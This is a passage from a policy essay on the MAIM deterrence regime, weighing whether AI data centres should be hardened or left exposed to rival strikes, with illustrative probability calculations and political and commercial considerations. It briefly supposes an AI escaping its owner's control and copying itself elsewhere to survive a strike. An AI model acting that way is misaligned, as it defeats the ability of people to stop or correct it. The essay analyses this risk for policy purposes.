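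Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his account, peace lasted because each side could still retaliate after a first strike, which made striking first pointless. Submarines and hardened silos helped by protecting the retaliatory weapons. MAIM instead keeps both sides constantly ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence, which he and his RAND colleagues feared would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

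The analogy depends on what a lab's AI would let a country do. If the AI mainly helps the country keep up with its rivals and defend itself, protecting the lab is like protecting a missile silo, and both sides have less to fear. If the AI could soon disarm the other side, protecting the lab is like building a missile shield that would let the country attack safely. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no moment at which one state can disarm the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to let one state leap ahead. The disagreement over hardening is therefore largely about how fast and how evenly AI will improve.

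Even if the rivalry would be stable once both countries had fortified their labs, either might attack while the other's bunkers were unfinished. To cover this period, Mazarr proposes that the countries promise not to attack each other, but he admits they trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

Fortification also makes it harder for outsiders to stop a project whose owner is losing control of it. Mazarr wants research on keeping AI under control, but that wouldn't help a government that sees this happening at a fortified site abroad. This is the strongest argument for keeping sites exposed, and it doesn't assume that either country wants to dominate the other. A strike would still have to be fast and well informed, and it would work only if the AI hadn't copied itself elsewhere.

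#### What a bunker reveals

Hendrycks and Khoja treat hardening as confirmation of belligerent intent when a state also refuses to negotiate and ignores milder attacks. Those two signs are useful evidence, but a bunker alone is weaker evidence of intent. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is bidding for dominance, and that 90% of states making such a bid would harden their sites. If 60% of peaceful states would also harden theirs, because they fear drones or a hostile neighbour, a bunker raises the estimate only to 27%. If an agreement against fortification cut that 60% to 5%, a bunker would raise the estimate to 82%.

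These percentages are invented, but they suggest that hardening is a reliable sign of bad intent only after most states have promised not to do it. No state has promised this, so a government that applied the rule now could mistake a frightened rival for an aggressive one. Wildeford and Delaney's alternative strategy shows how easily this could happen, since it would have the United States harden its sites out of fear of MAIM.

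#### Comparing exposure with a race

Delaney compares MAIM with an American race to superintelligence by how each might end. A MAIM regime could lead to nuclear war, or to slower and safer AI development shared between the United States and China. A race could end in American dominance. Both peaceful outcomes are good only if developers solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.

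Suppose that, to an American, an aligned future is worth 100 if the United States dominates it and 90 if the country shares it with China, while an unaligned future or a nuclear war is worth 0. If the slowdown under MAIM raises the chance of solving alignment from 60% to 80%, MAIM is worth 72 if it doesn't lead to war, compared with 60 for a race. MAIM is then better as long as its risk of nuclear war is below about 17%. If the slowdown raises the chance only to 70%, the acceptable risk of war falls to about 5%.

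The example favours MAIM by assuming that it produces a slowdown, which Delaney thinks is less likely than not. It also favours racing by giving it no risk of war, though Hendrycks and Khoja expect races to cause wars too. People who agree about every fact could still choose differently if they disagreed about how bad American or shared control of the future would be.

Some people reject both options. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting AI development before it produces systems able to automate AI research. States would then have much less reason to bomb labs or move them underground.

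### Terrorists and third countries

A building that China can destroy may also be vulnerable to attack by Russia, North Korea or a militant group. An agreement between the United States and China would not bind any of them, and some have no large AI projects to lose in return.

Militants are easier to deal with, because jammers, nets and guards can stop most of their attacks while leaving the site exposed to a superpower. This works as long as militants' weapons are much weaker than states'. If cheap drones come to carry larger explosives over longer distances, the owner will need stronger defences, which will be closer to those needed to stop a superpower.

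Other states pose a harder problem. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which makes the case for MAIM, says Vladimir Putin might also threaten sabotage, since Russia has little chance of getting superintelligence first. The strike model's author adds that a nuclear power with no AI infrastructure might threaten both leading countries to improve its bargaining position. Such a state could demand that everyone else slow down without giving up anything itself.

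Each additional state also adds its own chance of a mistake. If one rival has a 2% chance each year of attacking a harmless project because of bad intelligence, the chance of at least one such attack over ten years is about 18%. With three such rivals acting independently, it is about 45%.

Defenders of MAIM can reply that data centres would be no more exposed than cities, dams and power stations, which the fear of retaliation already protects from Russian missiles. But a threat of retaliation that deters Russia would also deter China, and MAIM depends on China being willing to strike. The United States would have to promise retaliation for every attack except a justified response to its own bid for dominance. Each government would judge for itself what was justified, and an American government is unlikely to announce in advance which attacks on its territory it would not retaliate against.

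The two leading powers might be able to adopt a narrower version by telling each other privately that they would treat limited sabotage of automated research as a warning, while telling everyone else that any attack would bring retaliation. This would be hypocritical, and a leak would embarrass both governments. But it would be closer than a public doctrine to how states have usually handled spying.

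### What the leader gives up

If both countries agree to leave their sites exposed, the United States puts far more hardware at risk than China does. In the strike model, China has about 14% of the world's AI computing power, falling to 9% by the time of an attack as the United States closes off imports, smuggling and remote access. The United States also gives up a bid for dominance that it has a better chance of winning than China does. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States might not want to lose the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic.

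China might object to the same deal for the opposite reason. If the model's author is right that China could hardly carry out a first strike on American AI, while an American strike on China would be very difficult but possible, leaving both countries' labs exposed to strikes would mostly benefit the United States. China would have to rely on hackers and insiders, which SL5 is designed to stop. Beijing could reasonably refuse a deal in which the United States adopts SL5 and both countries promise not to harden their labs against strikes.

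For an American government, the best argument for leaving labs exposed is that China would show restraint in return. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own in return for an American slowdown. The United States would give up some of its lead, but it would face less risk from a Chinese project going out of control. The deal would also help if a better Chinese training method put the United States behind, because it would then want to be able to strike Chinese sites.

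That insurance is worth little to people who are sure they will stay ahead, and according to Mazarr, most American officials assume they will. It is also worth less if the leader can wait until its lead is in danger before proposing an agreement, but by then the country catching up may no longer want one.

### Voters and investors

A president who agreed to leave labs exposed would have to defend the decision at home. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents to call any settlement made under a Chinese threat weakness and surrender to blackmail, whether or not it was wise. Some American analysts would also oppose a promise to limit the protection of AI sites, as the title of Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) indicates.

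Some groups also want the sites to be better protected. ARI (2026) wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, like energy and water. Its reasons include the corruption of training data and tampering with the supply chain, two of the covert methods that MAIM relies on. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that data centres have become more valuable targets for physical attack and asks Congress to update their security. It focuses mainly on people who gain physical access to a site, so Congress could follow much of its advice without protecting the sites from missiles.

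Investors have a more direct interest. After Iran's attacks in the Gulf, PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) warned that trillions of dollars of AI data centre investment faced growing geopolitical and security risks. Shareholders would dislike a government policy of keeping their company's most expensive buildings easy to destroy.

The government's best reply is that it isn't removing any protection. Very few commercial buildings could survive a missile strike, and voters don't usually demand bunkers for power stations. A president could truthfully say that AI sites have armed guards, jammers and strict protection against spies, and that an agreement spares taxpayers the cost of missile defences that might not work. For 30 years the United States accepted limits on the missile defence of its own cities, which surely mattered more to voters than data centres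 do. To reassure investors, the government could ask rivals to promise not to attack declared commercial sites.

American voters may also care less about AI dominance than strategists do. Delaney thinks the public doesn't see dominance as a priority and would care much more about avoiding nuclear war. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes growing local resentment of data centres, and warns that a foreign state could stir it up to obstruct the sites and the electricity and water projects they need. Towns that already object to a data centre are also unlikely to campaign for missile defences beside it.

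Political support for leaving labs exposed might not survive a first attack. If missiles or foreign saboteurs destroyed a data centre in the United States, voters would probably demand protection for the others within days, and a president who had promised not to provide it would face great pressure to break that promise.

### Companies that harden anyway

In the United States, private companies own most of the sites and decide how to build them. Abecassis suspects that governments may be reluctant to interfere because they fear losing their chance of winning the race. A company could therefore thicken its roofs or spread out its chips for commercial reasons, and China might mistake this for government policy.

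Companies have reasons to show that their sites are safe. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes a common security standard that would let owners prove to investors, insurers and customers how well their sites are protected. The proposal mainly covers attacks on chips, supply chains and weights. But once a good rating lowers a company's insurance bill, insurers could also ask for protection against blast, particularly in countries that have already lost data centres to missiles.

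A government can prevent the most obvious forms of hardening. Companies need official permission to install missile batteries, and they need permits for large excavations and grid connections. A government could issue those permits only if the company agreed not to build bunkers. The United States could apply the same rules abroad through export licences for advanced chips, for example by licensing chips for a campus in the Gulf only if its owner complied. Most companies would readily accept a ban on burial, since they would rather open a site quickly than wait years for a tunnel.

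Dispersal is much harder to control, because cloud companies spread their capacity over several regions for ordinary commercial reasons, and insurers would not want them to stop. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* recommends keeping detailed records of who owns chips and inspecting data centres, mainly to keep dangerous computing power away from terrorists. Such records would at least show a government how widely its companies had spread their research capacity, but the government would still have little reason to make them concentrate that capacity so that a rival could strike it more easily.
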